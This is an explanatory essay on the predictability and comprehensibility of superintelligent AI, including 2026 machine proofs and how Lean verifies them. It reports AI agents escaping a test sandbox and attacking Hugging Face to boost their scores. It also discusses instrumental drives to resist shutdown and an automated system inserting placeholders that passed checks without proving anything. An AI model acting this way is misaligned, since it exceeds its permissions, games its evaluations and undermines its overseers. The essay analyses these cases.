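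Bostrom went further than Hanson and argued that unpredictability should not be part of the definition of a singularity. If nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions. This argument shows only that such unpredictability would be unwelcome, but Bostrom also made some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such agents competed, he thought some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic reasoning.

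The programmer Hal Finney also challenged the comparison with animals. In the email discussion, collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he pointed out that insects predict some human behaviour quite well. Butterflies avoid people, some of whom do want to catch them, and cockroaches live comfortably in our kitchens. People might similarly predict the few things about a superhuman mind that matter most to them. This isn't very reassuring, because insects evolved to avoid us through the deaths of a great many that didn't, and they couldn't foresee new threats such as insecticide.

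Vinge gave some ground, reducing his claim to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would produce kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", but he later complained that little remained of the claim except that big changes would come with superhuman minds. His complaint seems fair. The weaker claim is probably true, but it doesn't help anyone work out which parts of the future they can foresee.

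### Sub-goals that most goals have in common

Bostrom's prediction about space assumes that a superintelligence would want more matter and energy, whatever else it wanted. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general argument for such assumptions in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". Suppose one machine is trying to cure malaria and another to prove theorems. Both will do better with more computers and money, and both will fail if somebody switches them off or gives them a different goal before they finish. So people could predict some of what a machine would do without knowing its ultimate goal.

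Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. If we found superconducting cables inside it, we could guess that they carried power efficiently, even if we had no idea what the aliens used it for.

The argument works best for machines with large, open-ended goals. A machine that has to translate one letter doesn't need a second data centre, and it will finish before anyone considers switching it off. If Heylighen is right that language models take their goals from their users and have no drive to preserve themselves, the prediction is weaker still. Nielsen made a similar point in 1998 when he observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. One can reply that companies increasingly want AI agents to carry out long projects, for which extra resources are usually useful.

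But even then the prediction is vague. It suggests that a machine will seek resources, but not whether it will earn them, ask for them or steal them. Telling the Future recounts how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, to get better test scores. Omohundro's argument would have led people to expect that agents might seek extra access if it helped their scores, but it would not have given anyone a reason to warn Hugging Face.

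### When the goal is unknown

Chess makes prediction look easier than it is, because we normally know that both players want to win. Suppose a strong player deliberately loses to her six-year-old son so that he enjoys the game. The rating formula gave her an expected score of at least 0.99. Its estimate of her skill was correct, but the formula applies only if she is trying to win. Similarly, if the friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport is secretly taking him to a surprise party instead, Yudkowsky will miss his flight, and the friend's knowledge of the city makes that more certain.

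Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's games because he knows Kasparov's goals. In 1998 Bostrom thought people might know a superintelligence's goals too, since its makers would choose them, unless they made a serious mistake. But while Deep Blue's engineers wrote the aim of winning into it, engineers now train AI systems by rewarding certain results, and a system may learn to pursue something slightly different. The people who set the tests in July 2026 presumably wanted to know what the agents could do, and did not want them to break into another company for a better score.

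Arbital suggests that people can also infer a machine's goal from the results of its past actions. If every action raised a company's profits, profit is a reasonable guess. But a machine whose goal is its managers' approval might behave exactly the same way for years, until it found a way to please them while losing the company money.

Knowing a machine's goals isn't always enough to predict the outcome. When two players have equal ratings, each has an expected score of 0.50, so a spectator who knows that both want to win still can't tell which of them will. If two governments had equally capable machines working against each other, people might be unable to predict either the moves or the result.

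How much an observer can foresee also depends on the observer. Michael Lorrey, another member of the mailing list, argued that the singularity is like a horizon, which moves away as one approaches it. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it like that, though he doubted that they would still be the same person. A machine of equal ability could presumably foresee about as much of a superhuman machine's behaviour as one grandmaster foresees of another's. Among ordinary people, the engineers who trained the machine would have a much better idea of its aims than the public, because they would know what they had rewarded.

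No one could predict every invention of a machine that far surpassed all human inventors. But someone who knew that the machine was trying to eradicate malaria, and that nothing equally capable was working against it, could expect malaria to become rarer, even without knowing which drug it would use. Without knowing the machine's aim, they couldn't predict whether malaria would become more or less common.

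## Are there ideas that no human mind could grasp?

People who can't predict which malaria drug a machine will invent may still learn afterwards why it works. Every year, students master discoveries from the last century that hardly anyone foresaw. The limit of comprehension is the stronger claim that humans couldn't understand some of the machine's ideas, no matter how much explanation they were given.

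### The case for fixed limits

Nobody can teach a dog algebra. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects that his dog can't even imagine that people make its food tins out of rock, or that machines make the long white lines in the sky. The institute published the comparison in an excerpt from his essay "A sliver of reality". The tins don't puzzle the dog because it has never wondered where they come from. If some ideas are as far beyond people, we have presumably never noticed that anything is missing.

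In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. His main example was the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. We know our own experiences through introspection, but we can't introspect our neurons. When we observe the brain, we find cells and electric currents but never an experience. McGinn argued that we build all our concepts from either introspection or observation, so we can't form a concept of whatever connects experiences to the brain. He thought the connection was perfectly natural, and that a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

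Our concepts may not have such narrow sources. Nobody has ever seen spacetime curve, but physicists arrived at the idea by asking what would explain the things they could observe. McGinn answered that reasoning from observations of the brain would only ever lead to more physical properties, which may be true but is close to what he was trying to prove.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had drawn a similar distinction in the 1970s, between problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. He gave a biological reason to expect mysteries. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, whatever allows a child to learn a language from a few years of overheard talk must lead her to consider some patterns and ignore others. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction.

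Neural networks need an inductive bias for the same reason, and theirs may differ from ours. A machine might therefore find theories that people would never have thought of. But people might still be able to follow such a theory once somebody explained it.

It's also hard to tell a mystery from a problem that nobody has solved yet. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and experts believed him until an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians published a paper the same day that verified the argument and put it into terms their colleagues could use. They had to simplify and improve it first. So at least one idea that had escaped people for eighty years was well within their grasp, although the proof used parts of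 number theory that people had already developed.

Wolpert (2022) makes a broader case for fixed limits. Brains use a lot of energy, so there is no reason to expect evolution to have produced one that could conceive of everything. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't even conceive of a question. Wolpert is especially suspicious of language. People write all their mathematics and science as finite strings of symbols, much as they write sentences. Either reality happens to suit this method remarkably well, or people notice only the parts of reality that do.

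The evolutionary argument makes it likely that the human mind has limits, but it's a poor guide to where they are. By the same reasoning, we would have expected people to be unable to do quantum mechanics, since it never helped our ancestors find food. And if finite strings can't express some part of reality, a digital computer can't express it either, because it works entirely with finite strings. Wolpert suggests that contact with aliens, or a "hyper-computer", might help people get past their limits, but a hyper-computer, in the usual sense, is a machine that can compute things no ordinary computer can.

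An earlier theorem of Wolpert's limits what any physical entity, including a machine, can know about the past, present or future, according to Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*. For example, if a device that can say only "yes" or "no" is asked whether its next answer will be "no", either reply will be wrong. A superintelligence would fail this test too, so the theorem doesn't imply that a superintelligence would have ideas people couldn't understand.

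### Does an explanation have to be complete?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that for some of a superintelligence's decisions, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that included all hundred facts and every weight in the network would just be a copy of the network. An explanation that gave only the two most important facts would leave out 98 others that contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

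Yampolskiy is right that there is a trade-off, but he requires complete accuracy, a far stricter standard than people normally apply to explanations. A bank manager can't list everything that influenced her decision either, and Yampolskiy accepts that people are "black boxes" too. A refused applicant mostly wants to know whether the decision was fair and what would change it. "You would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt" answers the second question, can be true without mentioning the other 99 facts, and is easy to test by running the network again with the lower debt.

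He also expects a barrier for any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This threshold doesn't mean much, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people and doesn't measure how hard an idea is.

Yampolskiy's comparison with simple computers is better. A machine with unlimited memory can check whether the brackets in a formula match, however long the formula is, but a machine with a fixed amount of memory eventually runs out of room to count the open brackets. Yampolskiy thinks people would fail to understand a superintelligence in a similar way, but he concedes that they could succeed in theory if they had infinite time. The limit he describes here is therefore a practical one of time and memory, which the physicist David Deutsch thinks is the only kind of limit on human understanding.

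### The case that people can understand anything

Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that a single machine can do the work of every other computing machine, given the right program and enough time and memory. A laptop from 1995 could run the largest AI model of 2026 with enough added storage and time. Deutsch holds that thinking is a kind of computation and that the brain is universal in the same way. A superintelligence could therefore be faster than people and remember more, but it couldn't have a kind of thought that they could never have. People can also use computers to make up for their lack of speed and memory.

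This gives Deutsch an answer to the comparison with the dog, because universality is a threshold. With ten digits and a rule about their positions, you can write any whole number, and no other notation can express a whole number that this one can't. If understanding works like that, then dogs are below the threshold, people are above it, and there is no higher threshold for a machine to cross.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that someone who can run a program can also understand what it does. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. Searle meant this as an argument about computers, but it also shows that a person can run a program perfectly without knowing what the conversation is about. A person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would eventually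 write down its conclusions, but might understand none of them.

A defender of Deutsch can reply that a student who learns Chinese differs from someone following the rulebook with a pencil, because her own brain comes to do what the rulebook did, and she understands. But Turing showed only that a universal machine can run any program if its memory is set up the right way. Anyone can wipe a laptop's memory and install a new program in minutes, whereas a brain has to reach the right state by learning. Nobody has shown that learning can take a human brain from its present state to every state that would count as understanding something.

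Deutsch can also cite historical examples such as general relativity, which baffled many physicists in 1915 and which undergraduates now study. This is real evidence, but until recently every explanation anyone had learned came from another human mind, so it is unsurprising that people could follow them. Explanations that a machine found on its own are a fairer test, but there aren't many yet.

Park describes an example in which researchers trained a small neural network to do modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. When they worked out how it got its answers, they discovered that it had found its own method, which turned addition into rotation around a circle. They could recognise the method because they already knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking patterns down into waves. Without it, they might have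 seen only a mass of numbers. This fits Deutsch's view, since people had the concepts they needed, but a large modern network might use concepts that nobody has invented.

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about a matter of principle, and their disagreement is hard to test. McGinn can't give an example of an idea that people couldn't grasp, because he would have to grasp it himself. If people fail to understand something, Deutsch can always say that they need more time.

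### Answers with no short explanation

Mathematics settles a narrower question, whichever of them is right. Some correct answers have no short explanation that anyone could give, including a superintelligence.

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints them. The first million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Counting proves that such data exist. A bit is a 0 or 1, so ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin explains in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits, but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings. At least one N-bit string therefore has no shorter description, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

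Yampolskiy uses this result to argue that some of an AI's decisions have no explanation simpler than the AI itself. But a successful AI is unlikely to be dealing with random data. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) draws on Chaitin to argue that in a completely random world, the shortest description of any event would be the event itself. There would be no laws to discover, and intelligence would be useless. So a machine that predicts the weather well must have found some pattern in it. The pattern might still be too large for anyone to describe briefly, however intelligent they are. A good description of English, for example, needs tens of thousands of words and their meanings.

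People also couldn't tell, in general, whether a long explanation was the shortest possible. Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system has a limit such that the system can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. A scientist with a million-page explanation would usually have no way to rule out a ten-page version.

Proofs have a similar problem, as Gödel pointed out in 1936. Suppose a formal system S is strong enough for arithmetic and proves only truths. A variant of his 1931 sentence is "This sentence has no proof in S shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". Like the original, it is true, because if it were false, S would prove a falsehood. S can't prove the original, but it can prove the variant by checking that every possible shorter proof fails. Any proof of the variant in S takes at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, though, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms,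 so a superintelligence couldn't write the proof down either.

Yet the argument in the last paragraph took only a few lines, because it assumed that S proves only truths, which S can't prove about itself. Gödel's speed-up result is that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable amount fixed in advance. A machine using new axioms might therefore have a short proof of something that would take people longer than the age of the universe to prove from their usual ones. People could follow the short proof, but they would need a reason to trust the new axioms.

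Even explanations much shorter than these can be too long for a person to finish. Yampolskiy suggests that a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12. Suppose the opponent has three reasonable replies to each of the program's 11 moves before checkmate. That makes 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. As with Deep Blue's calculations, a club player could follow any one of them but would be very unlikely to finish them all.

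### How much a person can take in

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can keep about four items in mind at once. In a typical experiment, coloured squares appear on a screen for a fraction of a second. After a short gap they reappear, and the participant says whether one of them has changed colour. The number of squares she remembers is roughly

N × (hit rate − false alarm rate)

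where N is the number of squares, a hit is a change that she notices, and a false alarm is one that she imagines. If there are eight squares, and she reports a change 70% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, her capacity is four. Yampolskiy uses the older figure of seven, which probably includes items that people had grouped together or repeated to themselves.

Psychologists have also tried to measure human capacity in bits. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* describes experiments in which people had to identify a stimulus picked at random from a known set. They averaged about 2.5 bits per judgement, enough to tell five or six possibilities apart.

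Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements of how quickly people use information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count how many different actions a person could take in a given time and convert the number to bits. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she works at about ten bits a second. They treat memory and puzzle contests in the same way:

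| Activity | Information and time | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

Their estimates for reading and for recognising objects are higher, up to about 50 bits a second, so ten bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. All these rates are still tiny compared with the billion or so bits a second that the senses collect.

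Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he told Zimmer (2024) in *The New York Times*, though he finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Those are the tasks that matter here, because people don't learn theories through balance reflexes. Others have cited photographic memory, but Zheng and Meister reply that people who had it would win every memory contest, and the actual champions are no faster than the table suggests.

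The figure also counts only information that affects the result of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The figure is therefore a bad measure of how much someone is thinking. A chess player may think hard for ten minutes about which of 32 legal moves to make, but her choice produces only five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second. Ten bits a second limits how fast people can take in ideas and act on them, but it is little evidence of how difficult those ideas can be.

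People also seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time. According to Zheng and Meister, even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

Reading speed is a more familiar limit. In 2019 the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined the results of 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 240 words a minute. Someone who read at that speed for eight hours every day for fifty years would read about two billion words. No one could read a longer explanation than that, however simple each sentence was.

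Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed ten bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than four gigabytes. The 175 billion numbers that make up GPT-3, a now badly outdated language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, occupy about 350 gigabytes in a standard format. A complete explanation of GPT-3, in Yampolskiy's sense, would therefore take nearly ninety such lifetimes to absorb.

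### How people have got round these limits

None of these capacities has improved much in recorded history, as far as anyone knows, but people understand far more than they used to. Writing explains part of this. Hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head, because there are too many intermediate results to remember, but a ten-year-old can do it on paper.

Better concepts can make ideas easier to understand, much as Gödel's stronger systems can make proofs shorter. They let each of the four items in memory stand for more. The digits 106614921789 are hard to remember until you notice that they are three famous dates. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds remembered about four times as many pieces as a beginner. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master had almost no advantage. James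 Clerk Maxwell needed twenty equations for his theory of electromagnetism in 1865, and Oliver Heaviside later condensed them into the four that students learn today.

When an explanation is too long for one person, people can divide the work. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and it fills more than 10,000 pages. Very few people, if any, have read all of it, and most of those who use the result rely on colleagues for nearly every page. We can fairly say that the profession understands the proof, but only because someone understands each part and people can follow how the parts fit together. People couldn't divide up an idea that one person had to grasp all at once, with fifty things in mind, unless somebody found a concept that combined those things.

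Groups also need a steady supply of trained people. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. If specialists retire without successors, understanding can disappear from a field even though human brains are as capable as before.

Much of the apparent disagreement about comprehension is about time. People with enough time and paper could understand Yampolskiy's longest explanations, the chess player's 177,147 lines and the proof with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. McGinn, Chomsky and Wolpert claim that some ideas would be beyond us even with unlimited time. Deutsch disagrees, and nobody has shown which side is right. The difference may not matter to an institution with a deadline. If a hospital has to decide this week whether to use a machine's treatment, and its doctors would need forty years to understand why the treatment works, they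 will have to decide without understanding it.

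## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics when machines overtook people?

Go players, chess players and mathematicians already have to deal with machines that do much of their work better than they can. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so players have had years to respond, while mathematicians have had a few months.

### Go players after AlphaGo

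Professional Go players have played better since machines overtook them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the change using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. Decisions were rated by how far the first estimate fell short of the second, with a smaller shortfall meaning a better decision. If the chances were 52% and 55%, for example, the player's move fell short by three percentage points.

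By this measure, the quality of play changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo's victory. Shin and colleagues also counted novel moves, those that had not appeared earlier in the recorded games. These became more common and became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the machines prompted players to give up traditional strategies and experiment.

The study compares play before and after AlphaGo but has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, so something else may have contributed to any change. It also uses a program to score play, so a player who memorised the openings it rates highly would score well without knowing why they were good.

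In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. This revealed that KataGo often fails to protect a large ring of its own stones when it is about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games against a top program, without a computer's help during play. So people can sometimes understand a superhuman machine's mistakes well enough to exploit them, although in this case another machine had to find the mistake first.

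### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Shin and colleagues couldn't tell whether players had understood the machine's ideas or copied its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people didn't already have, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

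AlphaZero represents a position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from these lists in three steps:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction v such that v·z is larger along the preferred line than along the rejected one. A direction that does this in many positions is a candidate for a concept.
2. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. If it didn't then choose better moves in other positions of the same kind, they dropped the concept.
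3. They also dropped concepts that human games already expressed about as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, not games won. The second step also selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another machine. The study therefore shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it can't show whether there are others they can't learn.

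### Teams of people and chess engines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer. For some years, a person with a good chess program could beat the program alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They were skilled at running several programs and deciding which to trust when the programs disagreed.

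The advantage of pairing a person with an engine shrank as engines improved. If an engine is hundreds of rating points stronger than its human partner, the partner will usually be wrong to overrule it. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly all games now end in draws. It's hard to tell from a draw whether the person contributed anything. Human chess survives mainly because organisers ban engines from ordinary tournaments.

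### The mathematical claims of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. As many as 10,000 agents reportedly worked on it, with many millions of dollars' worth of computing, Klainerman notes. The problem concerns an equation for how a fluid moves:

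∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as a paddle stirring it. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed at some point, which would be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

OpenAI's proof covers the forced version, in which f is not zero, and shows that a suitably designed smooth force can make the equation break down in finite time. Clay's official statement accepts this kind of breakdown as a solution, but most people who study fluids care more about the unforced version. Klainerman finds the proof technically impressive but thinks it teaches little about real fluids, because its solutions are highly unphysical and probably unstable. He would rather see a proof that fluids stay smooth for all time outside some exceptional set of starting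 conditions, but he says such a proof is still far beyond both people and AI.

The proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long and written in Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof passed checkers built and run by people outside OpenAI. Mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question.

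On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counts 719). They included claims about three other Millennium problems. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them might contain errors. No one has independently checked the whole collection.

The next claim was about the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The standard estimate of the number of primes below a billion is off by about 1,700 out of nearly 51 million. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which for a billion is about 31,600. In August 2026, after Claude had made progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported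 that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, but no version that a person could read. He said a machine-written draft existed but ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians would like to extend it.

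The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told *The New York Times* he was "98 or 99 percent certain". By the end of November, nobody had documented an error that would refute the proof, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

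Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but that is weak evidence about whether the proof is right. Clay's rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Posting a set of Lean files on a personal website has not started the two-year period.

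### What Lean checks

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list of names" in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that every function in the proof receives the kind of object it needs. Course notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only part of Lean that anyone has to trust. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a search program or a language model wrote the proof.

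This works only if the statement at the top of the file means what people think it means. Suppose somebody claims to have proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, such as 11 and 13, but has defined twins as two primes that differ by at most two. Every prime is then its own twin. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would mean only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago.

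Park describes attempts to translate OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean. One team used an automated system, but Lean's libraries lacked some of the number theory it needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation, but only by listing two deep theorems as unproved assumptions. Park concludes that formal proof depends on expert mathematicians rather than replacing them.

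Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask of any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann proof:

1. *Is the formal statement right?* Alpöge used the definition that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, and experts in number theory had checked it.
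2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file.
3. *Does it prove exactly that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's and found that they matched.
4. *Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?* Several kernels accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The fourth answer matters because Lean, like any software, has had bugs. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another that someone else wrote in a different language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved never to accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes ordinary set theory, which Gödel showed can't prove its own consistency, but nearly all of mathematics depends on the same assumption.

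Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, because the kernels determined whether the proof was valid and other people can run them without Claude.

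Computers can answer the last three of Buzzard's questions, but people have to answer the first. That was fairly easy in this case, because Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line and a number theorist can examine it and the definitions behind it in a reasonable time. The Navier–Stokes proof shows how a theorem can pass every check while experts still disagree about whether it settles the right problem. Lean also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. It confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but doesn't mark which of millions of steps contain the idea.

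### How long would the proof take to read?

A mathematician might read a dense argument at a page an hour. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 250,000-page proof would take one person 125 years. A team of 125 could finish in a year, but each member would have read less than 1% of the proof, and somebody would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

Three days after the announcement, Alpöge said that the figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That is still thirty years of reading. Others then produced much shorter accounts in ordinary mathematical language:

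| Version | Pages | Time at a page an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine draft, as Alpöge first described it | 250,000 | 125 years |
| Machine draft, as he later corrected it | 60,000 | 30 years |
| Account by the project rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 | 10 months |
| Account by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 | 7 months |
| Account by Michael Rubinstein (incomplete) | 265 | 7 weeks |

The original proof was an extreme case of the limit of volume, but it doesn't seem to be a case of the limit of comprehension. Specialists already understand the tools it uses from their own branches of mathematics, such as Galois representations and theta functions, but nobody has yet followed the whole argument from beginning to end. Alpöge himself said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times.

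### Can people shorten and learn a machine's proof?

The Riemann proof shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two versions, one of about 300,000 lines meant to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that both prove the same results as the original and that the compact version passed Rubinstein's checks a day later. Lean makes such editing much safer because a computer can check after every cut that the proof still works.

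A reduction of more than 99% in five days is less impressive than it sounds, because Alpöge admitted he had let the proof become absurdly long and said most of it was probably unnecessary. Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much mathematics there is to learn. Mehta reports that the start-up Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, 76,000 lines would correspond to only 36 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the fullest accounts of the Riemann proof run to more than a thousand pages.

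Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, divides the main argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one central idea is to construct objects so highly divisible that their divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, if a whole number is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000, it must be zero. If you can also show that it isn't zero, one of your assumptions was wrong.

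*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof works. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a particular line. A zero to the right of the line would make the count of primes stray further from its expected value than the proof's arithmetic bound allows, so there are none on the right. The function is symmetrical about the line, so any zero on the left would have a partner on the right, which rules out zeros on the left too. The difficult part is the arithmetic bound, which uses chains of transformations that get longer as the numbers involved get larger.

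People who try to simplify the proof also have trouble with that part. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but leaves an arithmetic bound of this kind unproved. Rubinstein's 265 pages also lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* (srednja.hr) reports that a Zagreb team led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the code into a readable article within days.

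AI did much of the work on these explanations, and nobody has yet reviewed the longest ones in full. Lean checks the code but not the English, so it would not detect a mistake in an explanation. Such a mistake wouldn't make the theorem false, but a student could learn a wrong reason for a true result. It is also too early to know whether anyone can teach the proof to people who did not help to explain it.

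In a smaller result, people took a machine's discovery further. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 but relies on complex numbers. About a month later, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that doesn't need them, so it works in more situations. They could do this because the discovery was short enough to examine by hand.

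### Is a proof worth much if nobody understands it?

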